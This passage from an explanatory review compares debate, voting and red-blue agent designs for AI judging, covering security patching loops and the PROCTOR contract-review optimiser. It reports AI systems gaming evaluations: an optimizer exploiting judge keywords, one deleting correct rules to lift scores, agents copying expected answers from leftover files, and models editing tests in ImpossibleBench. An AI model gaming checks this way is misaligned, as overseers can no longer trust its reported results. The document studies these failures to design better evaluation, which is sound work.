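| Five jurors, no personas | 81.3% | 0.54 |
| Five jurors with personas | 85.1% | 0.58 |

Using five jurors instead of one produced the biggest gain, 8.8 points. Giving the five jurors personas added another 3.8 points, and the choice of personas hardly mattered. In a separate test, ten randomly chosen sets averaged 85.9%, compared with 86.1% for the set the researchers picked.

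The table doesn't show the effect of the debate alone. Its first row, with one juror, has the same results on both measures as the single judge, which read no debate. If that juror did read a debate, the debate apparently added nothing. If it didn't, the table can't separate the effect of the debate from that of the larger jury. Separating them would require a test in which the same five jurors vote on the two answers without hearing any advocates, which would take five calls instead of 14. Without that test, D3's success could come mostly from asking five times and taking a vote.

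### Discussion against voting

Researchers have often compared debate with voting, but mostly using a different procedure that is also called debate. In this procedure, known as multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, in some versions until they agree. A vote usually settles any remaining disagreement. The models have no assigned sides, and there is no separate judge.

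Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested five agents on seven benchmarks and compared the result of their discussion with a plain vote on their first answers. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 open models on arithmetic, school mathematics, academic questions and common-sense questions. They compared three agents over three rounds with a vote among nine independent answers, so both methods generated the same number of answers. *MADIAVE* (2025) allowed each method ten calls to GPT-4o to infer product attributes that a listing doesn't state.

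| Experiment | One answer | Discussion | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues (Qwen2.5-7B, two rounds) | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Ferreira and colleagues (four tasks) | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| *MADIAVE* | 85.7% | 87.9% | 86.7% |

In the first row, the vote's lead comes entirely from arithmetic, where it scored 99% and discussion scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks the two tied, though the vote used only a third as many answers. With a Llama model, the vote was ahead more generally. Ferreira and colleagues found that discussion used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as the vote, because agents have to reread each other's answers. *MADIAVE* is an exception, and *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found a slight average advantage for debate, with many wins and losses that cancelled out.

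Choi and colleagues offer a theory of why discussion adds so little. An agent's belief can be pictured as an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so the agent answers correctly 60% of the time. The agent reads five answers from agents like itself and adds a ball for each. On average three are right and two are wrong, which makes nine right balls out of 15, still 60%. A single discussion can move the agent toward or away from the right answer, but the average doesn't change, a property called a martingale. By contrast, if five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68% of the time.

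The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons given for them. Agents that could recognise a correct answer would do better. When the researchers used the answer key to lock in each correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%.

Real agents do seem to learn something from each other. In experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, discussion corrected 7.6% of individual answers and turned 4.0% from right to wrong, and nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. But simply voting on the same number of answers worked at least as well. Discussion had also looked worse than it was because some transcripts outgrew the models' context windows, which left agents no room to reply. Fixing this shrank a deficit of 1.8 points to almost nothing.

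Personas lowered accuracy in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments but raised it in D3. The type of question may explain the difference. Ferreira and colleagues used questions with definite answers, and D3's personas added only 0.5 points on objective tasks such as coding, compared with 5.7 on subjective ones such as writing.

Splitting one long line of reasoning among several models can also lose information. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single model with several multi-agent designs, including a debate, giving each the same total number of thinking tokens. With 500 tokens, the single model averaged 39% and the debate 38%. The debate had a clear lead only with 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning. Tran and Kiela's explanation is that a message written from a model's context can't contain more information about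 the answer than the context itself. But a model that uses a long context badly may still benefit from a message that picks out the important parts.

Discussion has had mixed results in grading too. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey, reports that ChatEval's correlation with human judgements was about 10% to 16% higher than a single judge's. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often judges were inconsistent when comparing pairs of answers, and found that ChatEval increased inconsistency in three of four tests. With one small model, the share of inconsistent pairs rose from 13% to 33% on the easier questions. Panels of different models that voted were usually more consistent than their best member.

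Voting isn't guaranteed to help, however. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small models the correct answers and had them mark solutions. A vote among three of the best judges improved on the best single judge by only 0.06 points, and discussion aimed at unanimity lowered accuracy in every configuration they tried.

### Advocates before a separate decider

These results don't settle the question for D3, whose jurors read advocates' arguments and don't discuss the verdict. When Elasky and colleagues tested weak judges, a critic helped some judges when a second independent consultant did not, so argument can help in ways that extra text does not. Designers also keep dividing the roles further. For example, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes an examiner, an advocate, a challenger and a judge.

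Pavlíček and colleagues came closest to the missing comparison, although their task was fact-checking. For each of 300 claims, they supplied a fixed set of evidence. In their "Tribunal", an advocate and a challenger separately proposed findings with quotations. An auditor assessed each quotation without knowing who had proposed it or what it was meant to show, and ordinary code then derived a verdict or abstained. The same 9-billion-parameter model filled every role:

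| Method | Correct claims out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 186 | 3,754 |
| Vote of five | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,244 |
| Single judge, overruled when the Tribunal reaches a verdict | 195 | about 21,000 |

The Tribunal did badly on its own because it abstained on 132 claims. When it reached a verdict, it was right 78% of the time, about the same as the vote. When it was used to overrule the single judge, it matched the vote.

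The auditor mattered more than the advocate and challenger. Changing the auditor's model altered whether the result was correct on about 20% of claims, while changing the model behind the advocate and challenger did so on 8% to 10%. That is hardly more than the 8% difference between the single judge and the vote, which only shuffled the evidence and asked again. But the advocate and challenger never replied to each other, so this tested separate roles more than argument.

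Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, did test what argument adds to voting. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments, and the judges chose an answer both before and after reading the debate. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. Their majority vote was right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it, so for people, the debate clearly added something that voting alone did not.

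AI judges benefited much less. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some of them instructed to hold a false belief, the accuracy of their vote rose from 51% to 54%, which could be chance. Seven copies did no better than three. When no judges were given such instructions, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

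The study does support D3's decision to keep its jurors from conferring. When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority gave up their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority. When consensus was optional, minority judges who started with a correct answer gave it up more often than those who started with a wrong one.

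Panels of seven drawn from different models were the exception, improving from 58% to 64% through discussion. D3's five jurors all run on the same model and differ only in their personas, and any two of them agreed on about 90% of verdicts.

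## Attack, repair and a test that decides: red and blue teams in software security

D3's jurors have to rely on opinion, because no test can show whether a condolence letter works. Claims about software security are often easier to settle. If an attacker claims that a program has a vulnerability, someone can run the attack and see whether it succeeds. Red-blue designs let the result of such a test decide.

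### The loop in RvB

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RvB* (short for "Red Team vs. Blue Team"), implemented such a design with two AI agents. Their target was a pharmacy management web application running in an isolated container. They selected ten vulnerabilities in it. The red and blue agents had different tools but used the same model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash.

A round goes as follows:

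1. The red agent probes the running application and tries to break in, using at most 30 turns. It sees how the application behaves, but not how the blue agent decides on its defences.
2. If the attack succeeds, the red agent writes a report that names the faulty file, quotes the faulty code, explains the cause and lists the steps that reproduce the breach.
3. The blue agent reads the report and the source code, and can also inspect the running system. It locates the fault and edits the code.
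4. The application restarts with the patch in place. The repair is valid if the attack now fails and the service still works.
5. If the repair fails this check, the blue agent can retry up to three times.
6. The red agent attacks the patched application, and a new round begins.

The loop ends after five rounds, or sooner if neither agent produces a new finding, the patching step fails to run, or the number of vulnerabilities stays the same for three rounds in a row. The loop involves no training. Neither agent remembers earlier rounds, so only the repaired code carries over to the next one.

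The blue agent can stop any attack by breaking the application, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the repair was good. Huang and colleagues therefore recorded, for each vulnerability, both whether the attack succeeded and whether the service still worked. Suppose that out of ten attacks, one succeeds, six fail against a working application and three fail because the application is down. Although nine attacks failed, the defence success rate is 60% and the service disruption rate is 30%.

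### What the attack reports added

In the baseline, the defending side received no reports from a red agent and had to look for the vulnerabilities itself. The baseline's defence score combines the results of all five rounds.

| | Defenders alone | Red and blue agents |
|---|---|---|
| Defence success rate | Below 80% | 90% |
| Service disruption rate | Up to 60% | 0% |
| Tokens used | 6.25 million | 5.11 million |

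The red-blue loop started below the baseline, overtook it in the third round with 80%, and reached 90% in the fifth. It also used 18% fewer tokens, almost entirely because the agents had less to read. Huang and colleagues attribute both advantages to reports that give the fault's location and how to reproduce it. Such reports save the blue agent a long search and make it less likely to delete or disable things at random in the hope of removing a flaw.

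That is plausible, but it means the result depends less on rivalry than the name suggests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a risk report that includes RvB, contrasts RvB's "zero-sum game" with cooperative agents that "may hallucinate consensus". Yet neither agent was rewarded for beating the other, and a friendly tester who handed over the same reports might have helped just as much, since the protection against false consensus comes from running the attack again.

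The results also cover only ten vulnerabilities, so each one is worth ten percentage points, and the paper doesn't report variation between runs. The red agent's total of distinct successful attacks rose from five to seven, but a running total can't fall, so this is weak evidence that the red agent improved. Seven is fewer than the nine vulnerabilities that a 90% score implies. The score counts any failed attack on a working application as a successful defence, so it may include flaws that the red agent never exploited.

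Huang and colleagues offer a theory of why attacks should become more focused over time. They describe the red agent as holding a belief bₖ in round k, which assigns a probability to each defence that the blue agent might be using. Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain a belief is. They claim that it never rises from one round to the next:

H(bₖ₊₁) ≤ H(bₖ)

New evidence reduces entropy on average, but a single surprise can increase it. Suppose the red agent is 90% sure of one defence and gives ten others a probability of 1% each. The entropy of its beliefs is about 0.8 bits. If the next attack rules out the favourite, ten equally likely defences remain and the entropy rises to 3.3 bits. The agents in the experiment didn't calculate such beliefs, so the theory is best read as a loose description.

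The team also tried the loop on filters that block harmful requests to a chatbot, with more modest success.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

A much larger test was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). In the 2025 final, systems from seven teams had to find and repair vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software. According to *SoK*, a study of the final by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), the systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities, and the teams could also score with real ones.

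DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out what earned points:

| Submission | Maximum points | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a vulnerability | 2 | The submitted input reliably crashes the program |
| Patch | 6 | The program builds, passes its functional tests and no longer crashes on any known input for that vulnerability |
| Assessment of a bug report | 1 | The system correctly says whether the report is true |
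| Bundle of related submissions | 7 | Every link in the bundle is correct; otherwise the team loses the points |

The first three values fell steadily to half by the deadline. DARPA then multiplied a team's score on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate.

For example, a team that submits a proof and a patch halfway through the time allowed earns 1.5 and 4.5 points. Bundling them correctly adds half their sum, for a total of 9. If the team also sends three wrong submissions, r is one half and the total falls to 8.4. With nine wrong, it falls to 6.2. The penalty for guessing is mild, but Zhang and colleagues calculate that the team Theori lost 16.3 points to inaccuracy. Theori finished third, 8.7 points behind the runner-up.

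The most useful rule required each patch in the final to withstand every input that the seven teams and the organisers had found for the same vulnerability. In the semifinal, organisers had tested each patch against a single crashing input. The change meant that a team could no longer succeed by blocking only the attack it had thought of.

DARPA also tried to prevent reward hacking. Teams could not edit the functional tests or the code that fed inputs to the program. The rules also banned patches that merely hid a flaw. For example, if a program crashed because it released the same piece of memory twice, DARPA would not accept a patch that stopped the crash by removing every instruction that releases memory. The tests couldn't detect all such tricks, so the guide provided for further reviews after the round, some by people.

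### What the teams found and what it cost

The systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The 68% is a share of all 63 vulnerabilities, although the announcement describes it as a share of those identified. The teams patched about 80% of the vulnerabilities they identified.

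They also found 18 real vulnerabilities and supplied 11 patches for real ones. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real vulnerabilities, of which teams had patched 12. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026 in a follow-up programme with cash bonuses.

Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and DARPA put the cost at about $152 per competition task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful proof, patch, bug-report assessment or bundle, so $152 is not the price of a repaired vulnerability. It gives total spending as $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. At $152 per task, the total would cover about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues' figures add up to only 590 submissions, right and wrong, excluding duplicates. The $152 figure therefore probably includes many duplicates, as one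 team's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of the same vulnerability before it crashed.

Dividing the total by the 43 patched vulnerabilities gives about $8,300 each. This overstates the cost of a patch, since the money also paid for finding the real vulnerabilities and for seven teams doing much of the same work. But it is closer to what a buyer would want to know, though it leaves out the cost of developing the systems.

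### A verdict that argument cannot change

An executed test gives the decider a verdict that persuasion cannot change, which a debate judge does not have. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, one judge imagined a line of code that handled n = 0, a mistake that a computer running the program could not have made.

The attacker doesn't need to be credible or even intelligent. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program automatically generated inputs, and under ideal conditions it found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities. A fuzzer can't argue for its findings in a debate, but its crashing inputs are as good as an expert's as evidence of a flaw. The language models were still useful, since the competing systems found 22 vulnerabilities that the fuzzer had missed.

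One part of the final allowed a direct comparison between execution and judgement. The organisers sent out 13 bug reports, eight true and five false. Three teams mainly waited for a matching crash before calling a report true. Two of these made no mistakes but ruled on only eight reports between them. Two teams that asked a language model to judge could answer all 13, and got ten and nine right. A system that waits for a crash can confirm that a report is true but has no equivalent way to confirm that one is false.

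The third team that relied on crashes, the eventual winner Team Atlanta, used a language model to help match crashes to reports, and wrongly matched real crashes to two of the false reports. A test-based system can still depend on judgement wherever someone has to interpret the result.

Running a test does not remove the need for trust if the component under test reports its own result. In *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026), the attacker and repairer could propose attacks and patches, but a separate program ran them and recorded the outcome. *P2Patch* explicitly distinguishes this from "a natural-language debate between agents". By contrast, *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports that all 23 patches in a small trial passed a careful test in which the attack had to work before the patch, fail after it, and work again once the patch was removed. These results came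 from the AI worker's own transcript, and the researchers did not rerun the tests. The result may well be right, but it relies on the worker's word.

### A repair can fit only the known attack

A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the flaw is gone. The application may be down, or the attack may have failed for an unrelated reason, such as a missing file. Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore recorded a third outcome, "inconclusive", so that a broken test would not be counted as a successful repair.

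Even when the test runs properly, the patch may block one route and leave another open, like the leap-day patch that worked only for 2028. *PatchIsland* (2026) calls a patch "plausible" if it compiles, stops the known attack and passes the functional tests, whether or not it fixes the cause. Team Atlanta likewise describes patches that pass its checks as only "likely correct".

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, measured the difference for 11 AI agents on 213 tasks. The strongest three stopped the known crash more than 97% of the time. When the researchers also tried related crashing inputs, success fell to 75–82%. When they also checked that the program still behaved correctly on harmless inputs, it fell to about half. Across all 11 agents, testing only the known crash inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83.

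A program often crashes in a different place from where it went wrong. In one example, a compiler arranged some data incorrectly, and another part of the program crashed while reading it. An agent added a check at the point of the crash. This stopped the crash, but the compiler kept producing bad data, which could still crash other parts of the program or, worse, lead to wrong answers without a crash.

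Shen and colleagues deliberately chose vulnerabilities whose causes lay outside the chain of functions in the crash report, so the gap is probably wider on their tasks than on ordinary ones. The gap is still a warning for any developer who wants to use a single failing test as a training reward.

People also write incomplete fixes. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists incomplete fixes in three widely used Python packages, one of which later allowed attackers to run their own code. Iranmanesh and colleagues found 14 gaps in official fixes that developers later closed, one of them nine and a half years after the original fix.

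### Giving the attacker another turn

The obvious remedy is to let the attacker try again after each repair, as RvB does. *P2Patch* provides better evidence that this helps, since it covers 101 known vulnerabilities. Once a patch had stopped the original attack, the attacker looked for a different way to exploit the same weakness and found one in 41% of runs. Every new attack became a permanent test, and the final patch had to block them all.

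The researchers then scored the patches with a separate set of attacks that neither agent had seen. This matters because a patch may pass the tests used to build it but fail to block other attacks. Patches from the loop blocked 84.7% of the unseen attacks, compared with 78.1% for patches from a single attempt by Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. On attacks that the official fix had failed to stop, the loop's patches blocked 62.5%, compared with 42.1% for the single attempt.

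Repeated attacks help, but about 15% of the attacks that the official fixes blocked still got past the patches. As Iranmanesh and colleagues write, a search that finds no new attack shows only that this search failed. Suppose a hole remains and the attacker has a 30% chance of finding it in each round. If the rounds are independent, the chance of missing it three times in a row is 0.7³, or about 34%. That chance is higher if the attacker keeps overlooking the hole for the same reason.

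RvB is exposed to this problem because it can stop after three rounds without a change in the number of vulnerabilities, and because its red and blue agents run on the same model. If that model doesn't recognise a certain kind of flaw, the blue agent may leave it in place and the red agent may never look for it. The cross-team testing in the AI Cyber Challenge offers more protection against shared errors, since seven teams built their systems in different ways. But the teams never saw one another's patches, so nobody could design an attack for a particular repair. Zhang and colleagues suggest making such attacks part of future competitions.

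### Questions that no test settles

The check that a repair hasn't broken anything is often the weakest part. Huang and colleagues call it a "regression test", which normally means rerunning tests of the software's existing behaviour. Their examples of failure are an error page and a missing interface. If the check covers little more than that, a patch that makes the pharmacy's stock search always return an empty list could still count as valid, as long as the page loads.

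Zhang and colleagues found many subtler failures among patches that had passed every automatic check. They gave the crashing inputs for the 63 planted vulnerabilities to two repair agents, the general-purpose Claude Code and a simple agent specialised in security patches, both running on a model from early 2025. Claude Code produced patches that passed the automatic checks for 53 of the vulnerabilities, but human reviewers rejected 20 of them (38%). For the specialised agent, they rejected 26 of 57 (46%). Some rejected patches treated only the symptom, while others introduced a new bug or changed what the program did, including one that gave images the wrong colours along their edges. The competing systems generally did better, but the two leading teams had only 84% and 79% of their patches accepted.

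More tests would have caught some of these errors. For example, a test that compared the images before and after the patch would have shown the wrong colours. But someone has to think of that test first, and many review questions can't be turned into tests. The AI Cyber Challenge avoided most of these questions by defining a vulnerability as something that causes a crash when its test programs run. This definition left out any flaw that lets the wrong person read a file while the program runs normally, unless a special detector turned it into a crash. Developers can write fixed checks for some properties of text and prompts, and everyday code review can use a project's own tests, but neither will show whether a feature is worth the risk it creates or whether the maintainers will find a repair acceptable.

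Such questions need judgement, which takes a lot of work. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, using language models to write the patches cost about $340, and checking the patches by hand took two person-weeks.

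## Rules that overrule the AI judge: contract review with PROCTOR

Contract review is easier to check than letter grading but harder to check than software patching. Some of its questions have definite answers, such as whether a clause breaks a company's policy, but reviewers can't test a contract by running it. PROCTOR, which the engineer Vansh Wahi described in September 2026 in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, uses an AI judge for questions that need judgement but lets fixed checks and measured results overrule it.

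PROCTOR edits the prompt of an AI agent that reviews contracts, tests the agent on a suite (a set of cases with reference answers), and repeats. Wahi ran loops of this kind on company work for several months. The evidence comes from ten suites: two on commercial contracts (100 and 47 cases), seven on compliance policy (9 to 19 cases each), and one of 54 source code directories.

### Who may do what

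PROCTOR has four components:

- The Orchestrator runs the tests and handles the files. It is the only component that can change the agent's prompt.
- The Critic reads the cases that the agent failed and diagnoses what is wrong with the prompt. It may not suggest new wording, because a model that does both jobs can invent a diagnosis to justify an edit it already favours.
- The Optimizer turns the diagnosis into a patch, which is a short list of edits to the prompt.
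- The Teacher grades the patch. It considers whether the new rules would hold for unseen cases, whether the prompt is still well organised and concise, and whether the agent could actually follow it.

The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher have no tools and start each cycle with no memory of earlier ones. They work only from what the Orchestrator sends them.

The Optimizer is the proposer in this design, and the Teacher is an AI judge. No component has the job of attacking the patch. The Critic looks for faults in the existing prompt and examines a patch only after the test results get worse.

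Wahi's principle is that no component should both propose and apply a change, or both judge and act. The Orchestrator follows this only loosely, since it both measures whether a patch worked and edits the prompt. Because it has both powers, every important action passes through one place, where checks are easy to enforce, but a flaw in the testing program can distort every decision.

### The acceptance rule

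Let S be the current prompt, p a patch, and S ⊕ p the prompt with the patch applied. The Orchestrator applies the patch only if

M(p) ∧ T(p) = 1

and keeps it only if

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S)

M(p) is 1 if the patch passes all the fixed checks, T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves it, and ∧ means "and". R is the share of training cases that the agent passes. So the patch must pass all the fixed checks, the Teacher must approve it, and the measured pass rate must not fall.

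A patch fails the fixed checks if it does any of the following:

- It adds more than one worked example.
- It makes more than two edits, or more than five if the Critic has called for a restructuring.
- It tells the agent to read files, search, run commands or call outside services.
- It leaves the prompt unreadable to the program or changes the required output format.

Suppose an agent passes 12 of 18 training cases, and the Optimizer proposes a patch that adds a rule about renewal terms. The patch passes the fixed checks and the Teacher approves it. If the agent then passes 13 cases, the patch stays. If the patch fixes three cases but breaks four, the total drops to 11 and the Orchestrator can't keep it. A patch that fixes three and breaks three also stays, because the total hasn't dropped.

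The Teacher judges whether a rule reflects the law and policy of the field or just the test cases, which no fixed check can settle. For example, a rule to flag any initial term longer than 24 months is sound if company policy sets that limit, but overfitted if the Optimizer picked the number because three failing contracts happened to exceed it. The wording could be identical in both cases, so the Teacher has to judge where the rule came from.

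The Teacher also looks for stretches of about ten or more words copied from a training case. A few lines of ordinary code could do that more reliably.

### The pass rate still depends on an AI judge

The second half of the acceptance rule depends partly on AI judgement, because an AI judge helps determine R. In the two commercial suites, the agent writes free-form edits or findings, and an AI judge decides whether they satisfy a written assertion about each case. In the compliance suites, each case has three scores. Two come from fixed rules that compare the agent's yes-or-no answer and its quoted text with those of a human reviewer. The third comes from an AI judge, which decides whether the agent's reasoning matches the reviewer's.

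The judge made serious mistakes. For example, one clause set a 36-month initial term with automatic renewal, which broke the policy, and also contained a stray semicolon. The agent flagged the term as the main violation, but the judge failed the agent for not flagging the semicolon.

An optimizer can also learn to exploit the judge. In one of Wahi's loops, the optimizer found that the judge rewarded certain keywords and made the agent begin every explanation with a paragraph full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. This is reward hacking, as in DeepMind's training runs, except that the optimizer changed a prompt instead of a model.

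PROCTOR's acceptance rule wouldn't reject such a patch based on R, because the patch raises R. Testing the agent on cases the Optimizer had never seen probably wouldn't reveal the trick either, since the same judge would grade them. The only remaining check is the Teacher, which is another AI judge.

The parts of R that fixed rules determine have problems too. A quotation passes if its overlap with the reviewer's is at least one half:

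J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| ≥ 0.5

A and B are the sets of words in the two quotations. If the reviewer marked a provision with 40 different words and the agent quoted only the 18 that matter, the overlap is 18/40, or 0.45, so a correct answer fails.

Finally, R relies on the reference answers. A program that converted reviewers' feedback into labels marked a contract as compliant whenever a certain phrase was missing, even if the reviewer had written that the contract broke the rules. The agent correctly flagged one such contract for lacking mandatory tax clauses, but its answer was scored as an error because the label was wrong. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at reviewing contracts. None of the gates in the acceptance rule checks the labels.

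### A gutted prompt with a better score

Wahi also ran a simpler loop to tune an AI judge of code quality. The judge scores source code from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness, and a second model rewrites the judge's prompt to bring its scores closer to a set of reference scores. One measure of success is the mean absolute error:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

Here N is the number of items, ŷᵢ is the judge's score for item i, and yᵢ is the reference score.

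In an early prototype, the second model replaced the grading rubric with a placeholder. With no criteria, the judge replied in prose without the expected score fields. The test program couldn't read these replies, so it silently recorded a 3 for everything. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected the prompt with no rubric.

For example, suppose the reference scores for four programs are 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a working but generous judge gives 4, 4, 3 and 5. Its average error is 1. Recording a 3 for every program, without reading any of them, gives an average error of 0.5.

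A fixed rule, not an AI judge, approved the gutted prompt by comparing two numbers. Such a rule is only as reliable as the measurement behind it, and here an error-handling routine had become part of the measurement without anyone noticing.

Having the test program treat an unreadable reply as a failure is the obvious fix, but it can reject good work. In another run, a patch led the agent to return a list where the scoring program expected a single record. The findings in the list were correct, but the program crashed on them, which could reduce the pass rate to zero. PROCTOR checks the output format before the tests run to catch such changes.

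### Six rounds of judge tuning

The code judge consistently scored code too high. One library contained production passwords in its source code and silently discarded every error, yet the judge gave it 4 out of 5. The judge detected the code that discarded errors but treated it as good defensive programming.

Wahi made five changes to the judge's prompt after measuring the original version. The table gives the share and number of the 54 directories on which the judge's score exactly matched the reference.

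| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Directories | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original prompt | 46.3% | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 44.4% | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in backend code | 46.3% | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Instructions to verify step by step | 44.4% | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for a similar leak in user interfaces | 42.6% | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before scores | 51.9% | 28 | 0.57 |

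Only the last change helped, which was to have the judge write its justification before the score instead of after it. Wahi argues that a model that gives the score first will then make up reasons for it. Changing the order works, in Wahi's view, because the model can't ignore it the way it can ignore an instruction to be strict.

The numbers are too small to support much of this. The first five rounds differ by at most two directories, so they show no clear trend. The sixth round gained five directories over the fifth but only three over the original prompt, and each round was run only once. The fall in average error makes a real improvement more likely, but the size of any improvement is uncertain.

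The reference scores are also weaker than they look, because senior engineers scored only 15 of the directories and a model scored the other 39. Tuning had brought that model within 0.3 points of the engineers on average. The final judge matched the engineers on 12 (80%) of the 15 directories used for tuning. If it matched the same 12 in the full test, it agreed with the model's labels on only 16 (41%) of the other 39.

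Other studies disagree about whether the judge should give its analysis or its score first. In *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024), putting the analysis first gave better results on 85% of the measures. But when *BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen models on user satisfaction with chatbots, all three agreed more closely with human experts when the score came first. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Qwen3-Max reached 0.733 with the score first and 0.690 with the reason first. For an older model, the figures were 0.564 and 0.245. The reasons in these tests were only one sentence long, which left the models little room to work anything out. *SAS-Bench* (2025), on grading short exam answers, also reports inflated overall scores when the model scored the individual steps first. Developers therefore need to test the order on their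 own judge.

Rewriting a rubric does sometimes help. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) had a strong model write 12 candidate rubrics at a time for a judge of shopping chatbots, then kept the one that did best on a set of human-scored conversations. In one series of tests, changing only the rubric cut the judge's error by 27% to 33% compared with a fixed prompt. Wahi tried one rewrite per round, so a wider search might have found a better rubric. *SPLICE* (2026) also suggests that the search method matters. Across six judge models, rubrics refined step by step gave much more consistent agreement with people than rubrics chosen as the best of several independent attempts.

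But these gains can be fragile. When Kleinkop and colleagues abruptly changed the mix of conversations, some of the tuned rubrics did up to 12% worse than the fixed prompt until later updates restored their lead. The judge in these tests also received human scores immediately after each conversation, which a company could rarely provide.

### What the gates rejected

Over about 50 iterations, Wahi recorded 13 rejections or reversals by the fixed gates:

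| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the patch | 6 |
| The patch told the agent to use tools | 3 |
| The patch added too many examples | 2 |
| The patch replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| The agent passed a case that nobody should pass | 1 |

The six reversals are the strongest evidence in the field report. In each, the Teacher had approved a patch that then made the agent worse. One patch reduced a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Those percentages fit the nine-case suite on policy placement, which would mean a drop from eight passing cases to three. Rerunning an unchanged suite usually moved the result by one case at most, so a five-case drop is unlikely to be chance. Wahi gives no figures for the other reversals, so some of them could be.

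About one in eight of the Teacher's approvals was a mistake if it approved a patch in all 50 iterations, and the error rate was higher if it approved fewer. The Teacher reads patches without being able to see what they will do, and these results suggest that reading is a poor substitute for running the tests.

The other seven entries are less informative about the gates. Both patches with too many examples were within the limits in the Optimizer's instructions, which allowed three examples and four edits, but the fixed checks allowed only one example and two edits. The Optimizer lost an attempt each time, but the gates didn't prevent any known harm.

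The placeholder entry appears to be the gutted prompt described above. The table counts it as a rejection by an automatic gate, but according to the main text, the gate chose it as the winner and "only human audit caught it". Without that entry, the count is 12. The last entry is also doubtful, because an accidental test case exposed the cheating before Wahi made such cases a regular part of the design.

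The fixed checks never had to overrule the Teacher on a patch, because the Teacher never receives a patch that fails them. In practice, decisions depended on the test results rather than the Teacher's judgment.

### Cases that nobody should pass

That accidental test case was one of the 47 cases in the commercial suite. Its reference answer required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal violation. No sensible review would produce that answer, yet some runs scored 47 out of 47.

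The agents in those runs could read files, and earlier test results were still in their working folder. They found these results and copied the expected answers. One agent's recorded reasoning included the line "We will output this exact string." After Wahi deleted the files and removed the agents' tools, the pass rate fell to 68.1%, or 32 cases. The same happened in five other suites, where scores fell from 100% to between 35.3% and 88.9%.

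Wahi now plants such cases and calls them canaries, after the decoy passwords that security teams use to detect intruders. A perfect score triggers an audit before anyone relies on it. The method needs only one extra case per suite, and it can reveal copied answers even if nobody knows how the agent obtained them.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built whole benchmarks this way in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written specification and told the models to follow the specification, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of realistic software tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected a test and returned the answer needed to pass. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, which supports Wahi's decision to remove the agents' access to files.

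A canary can miss an agent that copies answers selectively, because the agent could fail the canary on purpose. It also wouldn't catch the keyword trick, because the agent in that case never saw the expected answers. The failing cases that the Critic diagnoses must not include the canary. Otherwise the Optimizer may try to correct the failure, for instance with a rule that treats full stops as violations.

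### Retries that teach the Optimizer what the Teacher likes

The Optimizer gets up to three attempts to revise a patch after it fails a fixed check, the Teacher rejects it or the pass rate drops. If the pass rate drops, the Critic also examines the newly failing cases. When the attempts run out, the Orchestrator restores the last good prompt.

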